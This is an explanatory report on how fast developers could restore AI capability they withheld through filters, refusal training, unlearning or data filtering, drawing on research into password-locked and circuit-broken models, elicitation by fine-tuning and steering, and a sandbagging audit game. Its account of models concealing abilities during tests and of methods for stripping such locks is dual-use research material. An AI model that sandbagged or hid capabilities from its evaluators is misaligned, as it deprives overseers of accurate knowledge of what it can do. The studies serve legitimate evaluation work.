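# How fast withheld AI capability can be unlocked, by the source of the restraint

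## Kinds of restraint and how unlocking time is measured

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often hold back some of their capability. A company may keep a finished model to itself, block some of its answers, train it to refuse, leave a subject out of its training, or decide not to train a larger model at all. Most writing on these measures is about how well they resist people who want to get round them. A separate question is how soon the developer itself could obtain the withheld capability if it changed its mind and suddenly needed it. The wait depends largely on what the restraint did to the model, and may be as short as changing a setting or as long as a new training run.

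### How developers make a language model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. Developers set the weights in stages. During pretraining, the training program feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), has it predict each next token, and slightly adjusts the weights after every error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on far fewer examples, chosen to make it good at particular tasks or to give it a certain manner. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program strengthens behaviour that scores well.

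Reinforcement learning used to be a modest addition to pretraining, but that can no longer be assumed. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining the open-weight model Beam took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, and its main reinforcement learning run took about four weeks on 10,500 chips.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that point. Reflection AI saved one every 250 steps of pretraining, mainly so that it could resume after hardware failures, and the run recovered from 103 interruptions. At that rate, the whole run would produce roughly 1,900 checkpoints of 7.7 terabytes each, or close to 15 petabytes, so a developer has some reason to delete most of them. Which ones it keeps matters later, because an old checkpoint may predate a restraint.

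### The restraints, from shallowest to deepest

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts restraints into three layers, which act on the training data, the learning process, and the system around the finished model. Comparing unlocking times requires a finer ordering, from restraints that leave the model's weights unchanged to the case where no weights exist.

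**Not releasing a finished model** is among the shallowest kinds of restraint. In 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, an example the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions briefly. The weights of such a model already contain its full capability, and the company's own staff can presumably use it whenever they like.

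**A deployment filter** also leaves the weights untouched. It is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are an unusually clear example because they share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The weights behind Fable can therefore do whatever Mythos can. Fable is open to anyone and has safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

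**Refusal training** changes the weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests without a filter. Siddiqui and colleagues class this as suppression of a capability rather than removal, because the model responds differently but keeps most of the knowledge it would need for a full answer. A developer may not have to reverse the training, because it may have a version of the model that never received it. Anthropic mentions a "helpful-only" version of its models, without any safeguards, that exists during training. Reflection AI gave its dedicated safety training to a second model, built from the same pretrained checkpoint as its most capable one, and then trained a final model to imitate both. If the company kept the capable one, it has a strong version of Beam without the dedicated safety training.

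**Performance hidden by training** results when someone fine-tunes a model to do a task badly unless a certain condition holds, such as a password in the prompt. The model keeps its ability to do the task well. Researchers build these password-locked models to run tests on, not as safeguards.

**Unlearning** is training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. How much of that knowledge remains is disputed and probably depends on the method. Siddiqui and colleagues write that unlearning is supposed to actually remove knowledge, but they cite a series of studies in which supposedly erased knowledge came back, either by accident or through deliberate attempts to recover it.

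In **data filtering**, the developer removes text on a subject from the training data before training the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. If the filter works, the weights hold nothing on the subject beyond what neighbouring subjects imply. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the filter has to catch almost every relevant document, and that a model may be able to work out the missing material from harmless text. A filtered model can therefore retain more than its developer intended, which makes it less safe but leaves less to restore if a developer wants the ability back.

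**Training omitted in one field** is a milder measure. The developer keeps the general data but leaves out the specialised exercises that would make the model excellent at, say, breaking into computers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". In tests, its cyber skills were stronger than those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but weaker than those of Mythos 5. It had improved at finding software vulnerabilities but remained far behind at exploiting them. Anthropic does not present the omission as a restraint, while the commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the weaker cyber skill partly to avoiding relevant training. Either way, the weights hold a fair amount of cyber ability without targeted training, but not the most advanced skills.

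**A larger model that the developer never trains** has no weights. The developer has only a smaller model, data, working code and a forecast of the larger model's performance. The forecast can be accurate. Reflection AI trained a series of models of increasing size before Beam, fitted a curve to their prediction errors, and found that the full-sized model's error fell on the curve. But a forecast of prediction error doesn't specify which abilities the larger model would have, and the developer can't use it to perform the model's tasks.

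### Exhibiting a capability and possessing one

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer a more precise way to say that a capability "remains in the weights." Their definitions are informal, and they say they know of no rigorous ones. An AI system *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not contain a French–English dictionary.

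If such a prompt exists but a given party does not know it, Greenblatt and colleagues call the capability *hidden* from that party. The same weights can therefore have a capability that is hidden from an auditor but not from the developer. It is also hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out.

As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, the definition covers what a person could get from the model by prompting, but not what fine-tuning could easily bring out. Fine-tuning matters more for the present question, and it is open to anyone who has the weights or fine-tuning access. After unlearning, a model might fail at the erased subject under every prompt and recover it after a little training. Under the definition, the model does not possess the capability, but a developer with the weights could still recover it, though someone would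 have to measure how much effort that takes. The capabilities a model possesses under this definition are therefore a lower bound on what its owner could get out of it.

### Who does the unlocking

The developer has the weights, any old checkpoints it kept, the training data (perhaps including the text it filtered out), the staff who built the model, and the chips. An outsider may have only an account with a service. A deployment filter or a decision not to release the model is a real barrier to such an outsider but barely hinders the developer.

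An outsider with a copy of released weights faces only the restraints inside the weights, because filters that run on the developer's servers are not included. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot recall released weights, and that other people can remove the safeguards more easily and use the model where nobody monitors it. The outsider still lacks the developer's data, its unpublished checkpoints and usually most of its computing power, but can sometimes add capability by distillation, which means fine-tuning one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to the same report, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A developer at the frontier gains little from distillation, because it requires a stronger model to copy and the developer may already have the strongest.

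Some parties have more access than ordinary users but less than the developer. Anthropic lets outside evaluators test versions of its models with and without harmlessness training, and it gives vetted customers a looser filter. An unlocking time therefore means little unless it is clear which party it applies to.

### The terms of unlocking time

Unlocking time runs from the decision process that lifts a restraint to the point at which the capability works and someone has tested it. It is the sum of four terms:

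*unlocking time = decision + preparation + (training compute ÷ cluster throughput) + testing*

Dividing training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP) by throughput (the number of operations a cluster of chips performs per second) gives the training time in seconds. This time is zero when the restraint is a filter, but it may be most of the total unlocking time for a larger model that nobody has trained.

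A rule of thumb gives the numerator. Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where the parameters are the individual numbers among the weights. For each token, the model uses roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more to work out the corrections. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model, for which its scaling analysis suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The rule gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for those figures, about 5% too high. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the rule counts only the active ones. Beam, for example, has 501 billion parameters but activates 23.4 billion, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training it on 23.8 trillion tokens.

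For the denominator it helps to fix one reference cluster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, identify xAI's Colossus as the leading system of March 2025, with 200,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No real run reaches that, because chips wait for data and for one another. If utilisation, the share of the theoretical speed that goes into useful training, is 40%, then

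*200,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second*

At this rate the Llama 3 budget would take about five and a half days.

The 40% is the least reliable number in that line. It comes from Meta, which measured 38–43% when training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning infrastructure, still uses that run as a reference point and sets efficiency at 42%. But 16,384 chips are a twelfth of 200,000, and coordination tends to get harder with size. Reflection AI reached only 21% in steady running, on newer chips and with a model of a different design, and 18% once it counted the slow stretches after restarts. An estimate at 40% would have put Beam's pretraining at seven days, but it took 21.9. The company's own figures explain most of the difference, since 18% utilisation, with 77% of the elapsed time going into progress that it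 kept, gives about 20 days. A training time calculated from the reference throughput could therefore be too short by a factor of three.

The reference line also has an error in the other direction. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems doubled in performance every nine months. If that has continued, the largest cluster in autumn 2026 has around four times the capacity of the one in the reference line. The reference is a fixed measure for comparing restraints, not an estimate of what the best-equipped company now owns.

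The quotient is also misleading for small jobs. The *Deep Ignorance* training took about five days on 128 H100s at 56% utilisation, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP. By the quotient, the reference cluster would finish that in six and a half minutes, but nobody could usefully spread such a small run over 200,000 chips, and starting the job might take longer than that. The rule of thumb also does not apply neatly to reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating attempts rather than training on them. In Reflection AI's large run, about 80% of the resources went to the machines that generated attempts.

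The other terms have no formula. Decision time depends on who has to agree. Preparation can mean finding an old checkpoint, or assembling data and checking a new configuration. Before committing its full cluster, Reflection AI ran the final set-up at reduced scale and compared error, speed and memory use with their expected values. It had also processed 245 billion raw web pages to get its web text, and a second run could reuse most of that work.

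Testing may be the hardest part of the unlocking time to shorten, at least where it needs people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a pre-release trial of whether a model helps non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The trial involved 527 participants and 67 expert graders, and another round of tests followed after the developer added safeguards. More chips would not have sped up the recruitment of those people. Anthropic saves some time by evaluating several snapshots during training, so that part of the testing overlaps with the computation, and it may skip its most laborious trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Neither measure helps much when a capability is new and the developer wants it at once.

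### When withheld capability counts as a reserve

A developer might want a withheld capability back in an emergency, for instance if a rogue AI escaped its makers' control. The capability is a usable reserve only if it already exists or the developer can restore it in time, the holder has the means to restore and run it, and someone can test the result before relying on it.

A holder can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A model may have a capability that its developer cannot use because the developer does not know it is there or how to bring it out. A company may know how to train a larger model but have its chips tied up elsewhere. Even during Beam's pretraining, Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Holders also differ in their means, so the same published weights may be a reserve for a firm with a large cluster but not for a university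 group.

Testing is the easiest condition to overlook when measuring unlocking time, because a model can run long before anyone knows how well it works. How much testing is enough depends on the use. A developer that switches off a filter may already have measured how the model behaves without it, as Anthropic had with Mythos 5.1. But if a developer restores erased knowledge or rushes to finish a larger model, nobody will have tried the resulting model, and the developer would have to decide during the emergency how far to trust it.

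## Theory: bringing out an ability compared with teaching one

To estimate how long it will take to restore an ability, a developer needs to know whether the ability is still in the model's weights. If it is, a better prompt or a little training may bring it out, which researchers call elicitation. Otherwise, the developer has to teach the model the ability through training.

### Why the two look alike from outside

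Suppose two models have to sort statements into group A and group B. True statements belong in A and false ones in B, but the instructions leave that out. One model can't tell true statements from false ones. The other can, but it hasn't been told which group is which, so it guesses at random. Both score 50%. After fine-tuning on correctly sorted examples, both score well. Neither the starting score nor the improvement shows which model could tell true from false before fine-tuning.

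Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish bringing out an ability from teaching one by measuring how much information the training had to supply. A model that already knows the subject only has to learn what the letters mean, which might take one sorted example, while a model that doesn't know the subject has to learn it, which should take many.

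### Excess description length, step by step

The measure begins with the loss, the error score that training reduces. If a model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, its loss on that question is −log₂ *p* bits. A model guessing between yes and no gives each a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 93%, its loss is about 0.1 bits.

Information theory gives a way to turn a model's predictions into a code with short codewords for likely answers and long ones for unlikely answers. The loss is also the length, in bits, of the correct answer's codeword.

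Donoway and colleagues then imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training program. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's current predictions and sends it to Bob, who decodes it with his copy. Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical, and they repeat the process for each remaining answer. At the end, Bob can reproduce Alice's trained model without having received any of its weights. The total length of her message is the sum of the model's losses on the answers, each measured just before the model trains on that answer.

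Part of that message is of no lasting use. Even the finished model has some loss on new questions, so some bits per answer remain that training could not save. Donoway and colleagues subtract them, and call what is left the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ∗)]

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on question *xᵢ* with answer *yᵢ*, and θᵢ₋₁ are the weights after training on the previous example. L_test(θ∗) is the finished model's average loss on separate test questions. If training goes through the examples several times, only the first pass counts towards the sum, because Bob already has the answers by the second. EDL is therefore the information from the training answers that is stored in the weights and helps with new questions.

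Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if the training and test questions are drawn independently from the same source and no training step raises the model's expected loss on that source. Each term in the sum then compares an earlier model with a later one that is, on average, at least as good. The second condition can fail if the training steps are too large, or if training continues until the model memorises its examples and gets worse at new ones. A negative EDL is a sign that training has made the model worse in this way, though a single measurement can also fall slightly below zero by chance. Shuffling the answers at random should keep EDL close to zero however long training lasts, so it is a convenient check on the measurement.

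### Two models with the same start and finish

Two hypothetical models both start at 1 bit of loss per yes/no question and end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after the first example, so Alice uses 1 bit for the first answer and 0.1 bits for each of the other 99, or 10.9 bits in all. The finished model would need 10 bits for 100 new answers, so the EDL is 0.9 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly, by 0.009 bits per example, so Alice uses about 55 bits and the EDL is about 45 bits.

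The first model resembles the one that could already tell true from false. A single yes/no answer can hardly have taught it the subject, so most of what it needed was probably already in the weights. The second model absorbed about fifty times as much information for the same improvement, as one would expect if it was learning the subject from the examples. A small EDL with a large improvement is good evidence that an ability was already there. A large EDL is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because a badly chosen training procedure can also prolong the learning of something simple.

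The two models also respond differently to more data. If each follows the same curve when training stops early, the EDL per example comes out as follows:

| Training examples | Loss drops at once (bits per example) | Loss falls evenly (bits per example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.45 |

Donoway and colleagues treat the change in value from one example to the next as the characteristic difference between elicitation and teaching. Each further example adds less than the one before in elicitation, but examples can become more valuable for a while in teaching. This is because a skill may have many parts, and the model does badly until it has seen most of them. In their simplified model of such a skill, with 50 parts and one part per example, the EDL per example peaks at around 90 examples, and it takes about 225 on average to see every part. After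 that, new examples mostly repeat old ones.

Their further claim, that one yes/no answer can determine which of a great many possible rules a model should follow, is overstated. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely rules takes about 10 bits, and a yes/no answer supplies at most one bit on average. Answers to ten well-chosen yes/no questions would be enough, and a written demonstration can easily contain more than ten bits. So their explanation of why so little data is enough still holds, though elicitation needs slightly more than they suggest.

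### Abilities that are present but rare

There are many degrees between an ability being in the weights and being absent. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish elicitation from creation by what a model can practically produce. In principle a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so they ask which behaviour turns up within a limited budget of attempts and computing. They call the set of such behaviours the model's "accessible support". Some of it appears in ordinary use, and some only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. Other behaviour requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling can't reliably get through. Li and Liu call training elicitation if it makes accessible behaviour more frequent, and creation if it extends the accessible set.

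A large improvement on a benchmark can look like a new skill when training has only made a rare behaviour common. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is its reward, and then rescales. An answer that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts becomes as common as its alternative if its reward is about 6.9β higher. For an answer that appears once in a million attempts, the difference is 13.8β, only twice as much. A moderate change in the reward or the penalty can therefore turn a very rare behaviour into the usual one.

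Before training anything, a developer can apply this test by running the withheld model many times and counting successes. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and a program can recognise the successes, the developer can use the ability straight away, at roughly 1,000 times the running cost. Li and Liu accept that the line depends on the budget, and they offer no single way to calculate it.

It also seems that a model can partly know a fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on medical terms paired with their identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs of disease. Before fine-tuning, the model already held information about some identifiers that it could not reliably give. This latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a pair.

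### Tests of the theory

The most direct test is to vary what a model has already learned. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments in which they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information a target task required. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and training on the target task went from looking like teaching to looking like elicitation. Because the researchers controlled the earlier training, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between models that differ in many ways. They report the same general patterns in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks.

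*Bits That Count* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the same measure to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits in a single example unlocked a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Greenblatt and colleagues ran a related test with abilities they had deliberately hidden in their password-locked models.

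Another approach limits how much of the model training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which can change every parameter. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered.

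A hundred parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. The new values can't have contained much knowledge of a subject, so most of what those models gained must already have been in the fixed weights. But 50% is the best case, and closing the other half of the gap took far more parameters, so part of that half may have come from teaching.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a method that steers the whole model through a few adjustable numbers. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 40.3% before this training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes, therefore gave about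 two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and 196 numbers gave 87%.

Their more famous figure is less secure. They report that training 13 numbers raised a model's score on GSM8K (school-level word problems) from 76% to 91%. But their fuller table lists the same model at 88.2% before training, and a smaller model at 76%. If the table is right, training the 13 numbers added less than four points.

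Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also mention that the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case the result could partly reflect familiarity with this kind of test. Llama models, made by Meta, generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. The work covers only mathematics, and Morris and colleagues don't claim that the result carries over to other fields.

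### Where the measure can mislead

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data, which Donoway and colleagues regard as a real property of learning rather than a fault. Morris and colleagues showed how much the choice of algorithm can matter by comparing two of them, though they measured trained parameters, not EDL. With 13 trained parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written solutions, reached 83%. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

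Their explanation is that a written solution mixes what matters for the answer with incidental wording, and supervised training makes the model learn both. A reward depends only on whether the answer was right. So a developer may be wrong to conclude that the ability is gone because one method takes a lot of training to bring it out. The EDL theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, and Donoway and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for later work.

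Answer formats cause a different error. If a test requires the words "The answer is" before each answer, a few examples will teach a model to write them, and its loss will fall quickly. This drop looks like elicitation even if the model is no better at answering the questions. Someone who stops there could conclude that the rest of the ability can be brought out with as few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself or teaching the format beforehand.

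EDL can also be low when a model has been taught something narrow. If the model learns a rule that saves 1 bit on each question it applies to, but it applies to only 1% of the test questions, the average saving is 0.01 bits per question. A specialised skill needs its own test set because it would barely affect the EDL on a broad one.

### Bits are not hours

EDL doesn't measure time. Alice needs no extra bits to go through the same examples five times, but doing so takes about five times as much computing as going through them once. EDL also leaves out the work of finding good examples and suitable training settings.

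For example, in each GSM8K run to train those 13 numbers, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem on each pass, producing 90,000 written solutions. Morris and colleagues also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds for every update size, or 21 runs. Finding the 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, may therefore have taken nearly 1.9 million attempted solutions. A developer that had rehearsed the procedure would not have to repeat the search, which is a good reason to rehearse before an emergency.

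Even so, the training can take little computing. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) describes a small adapter for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. An adapter is a set of added weights that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. This one had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model and was trained on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model trained for long written reasoning. It raised the score on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 23% to 50%, compared with 60% for full fine-tuning. Across three tests, the adapter achieved 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

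Ward and colleagues trained on roughly 10 million tokens in five passes, using eight H200 chips. That is about 10¹⁹ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The run would take about 50 minutes if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation, or under two hours at 20%. Testing the result properly would probably take longer than the training.

The estimate leaves out the source of the solutions, which were distilled from DeepSeek R1. A developer at the frontier may have no stronger model to copy. It would then have to get its examples from people or from its own model's successful attempts.

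### A reserve held in a small model

Elicitation may also depend on the size of the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5 on written solutions, or reasoning traces, from DeepSeek R1. Just 29 traces recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved slightly or got worse. To test whether the large model improved only because it had more room for new material, the experimenters also trained it with an adapter about 0.03% of its size, and it still improved substantially.

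The 29 traces contained more information than their small number implies. If they were as long as those Ward and colleagues used, about 10,000 tokens each, they contained about 290,000 tokens in total. That is very little compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but much more than the single bit that separated the two letters in the sorting test.

The small models got better at predicting traces they had not trained on, even though their reasoning scores stayed flat or fell. They had apparently learned what such reasoning looks like without learning to do it. This is a problem for any measure based on loss, because an EDL calculated over whole traces would count that improvement as useful information. A developer checking a reserve should look at task performance, not only the loss.

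A developer that keeps a small model and a file of good examples therefore can't assume that it has a larger model's reasoning in reserve. The examples may bring out little if the small model lacks that ability. In that case, the developer has to teach the small model or train a larger one, and both take more than a handful of examples. The same is largely true of knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data.

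The failure of 29 traces does not prove that small models lack the ability, because long solutions from a much stronger model may be poor teaching material for them, and another method may work better. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used reinforcement learning on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, with one A40 chip and less than 24 hours per model. General-purpose models with large adapters improved significantly on mathematics tests, but the same treatment made performance collapse in some models, including one already specialised in mathematics. A small model can therefore have some kind of untapped ability, but whoever holds the model would have to try the procedure on it to find out.

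Within the Qwen2.5 family, Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning, in absolute numbers and not just as a share of the model. They expect that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful for many tasks, though this extrapolates from mathematics results on much smaller models. If this holds, a finished large model is the better place to keep an ability for later use, but anyone who steals its weights could bring the ability out just as easily as its holder.

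## Experiments on abilities a model has but does not show

In many experiments, researchers take a model that does a task well, train it to do the task badly, and measure what it takes to restore the good performance. They hide the ability themselves because, when fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, they cannot be certain that the ability was there beforehand. These experiments are the closest thing to a direct measurement of how long it takes to unlock an ability that is still in the weights, though the restraint is artificial and most of the models are small.

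### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 with their password-locked models. They trained the models on good answers to prompts that contained the password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that lacked it. The locked model's score with the password served as a ceiling, which they tried to reach without using the password.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters and came from DeepSeek and Mistral. The weak answers came from Pythia models, mostly one with 1 billion parameters. The four main tasks were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers dozens of academic subjects.

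When the task called for a long answer, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. The bit-counting behind excess description length is consistent with this. Choosing one of four options supplies at most 2 bits, so 300 such answers supply at most 600 bits, about as much as a program of moderate length can contain.

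Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 passes over a 500-token demonstration would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or roughly five seconds on one H100 at 40% utilisation.

The quality of demonstrations matters far more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability, and adding more of these answers did not help. They point out that this weakens a 2024 safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to measure its abilities in dangerous fields.

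The style of the training answers can also hinder unlocking. On the task of explaining mistakes in programs, models trained on correct reference explanations never reached the ceiling, probably because they could not imitate them well. When trained on answers in the strong model's own style, they came very close to the ceiling on every task. A developer that plans to lock an ability and may want it back could therefore save some of the unlocked model's answers first.

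Unlocking also spread beyond the subjects in the demonstrations. Training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics completely restored the others, and a model locked in both programming and mathematics recovered both abilities after training on either. More surprisingly, this usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with, so this was not a hard test. Demonstrations from a subject that was not locked were not very effective.

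If nobody has good demonstrations but a program can check answers, reinforcement learning is the natural alternative. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which the model attempted 640 problems and then trained on the best 64 attempts. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the weak model's answers were so rarely correct that there was little to reward. It recovered nothing from a model that produced random tokens. Even the successful runs needed up to 32,000 attempts, whereas one demonstration might have been enough. Adding some training on mediocre demonstrations often shortened the process.

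### Harder locks

A lock that one example can undo may just be weak. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger lock using circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a task instead of having it copy weak answers. They compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs without changing its weights.

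On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. Circuit-breaking therefore matters most to an outsider who can send prompts but cannot train the model. A developer can still fine-tune, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend doing so whenever possible.

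Two later studies weaken the case for that recommendation. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a better form of steering did as well as fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The same method also recovered hidden programming ability in three models that specialise in code. Steering needs no training run, so where it works it removes training time from the unlocking time, though finding the right intervention still takes effort.

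The other study found cases in which fine-tuning did badly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models with both kinds of lock. Attention heads are the parts of a model that pass information between words, and the study's own method intervenes on them. Some of its accuracy figures, in per cent, are these:

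| Method | Password-locked, base model | Password-locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Intervening on attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

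On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, but on the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning worked about twice as well as the examples. Fine-tuning was also erratic. Over five trials of training all the weights of the password-locked base model, results varied by about 17 points either side of the average.

It isn't clear why these password locks were so much harder to remove than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues removed with a handful of demonstrations, though the training settings may be part of the reason. Since each attempt takes few resources, a developer would benefit from preparing several methods and running them at the same time.

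### Finding a hidden ability and restoring it

These experimenters all knew which ability was missing, whereas *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested people who did not. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. The team, most of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the experiment as a contest between a red team that prepared models and a blue team that examined them.

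The red team supplied five models named after trees. Cedar and Oak were sandbaggers built from Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, and both imitated a Llama model with 8 billion parameters unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses hacking skills to find hidden text on a practice system. The other three were harmless decoys built on different models. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

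The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal signals, but was not allowed to train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three decoys a probability above 90% of being a sandbagger, and it named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. In a further 80 person-hours, the team could also train the models. It then classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its answer on Oak from right to wrong, so it finished with two of the five correct.

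Training restored abilities far better than that score suggests. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. On every task where it had been hiding its ability, Cedar then scored higher than it had with its password. Oak gained 36 percentage points on the capture-the-flag exercises after the contest was over. The blue team had run out of time to set up training for tasks that involve tools, so preparation, rather than data or computing, delayed Oak's recovery.

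These gains are probably slightly inflated, because the team trained for many passes and kept the version that scored best on the test itself. But the gains are much too large for this to explain most of them.

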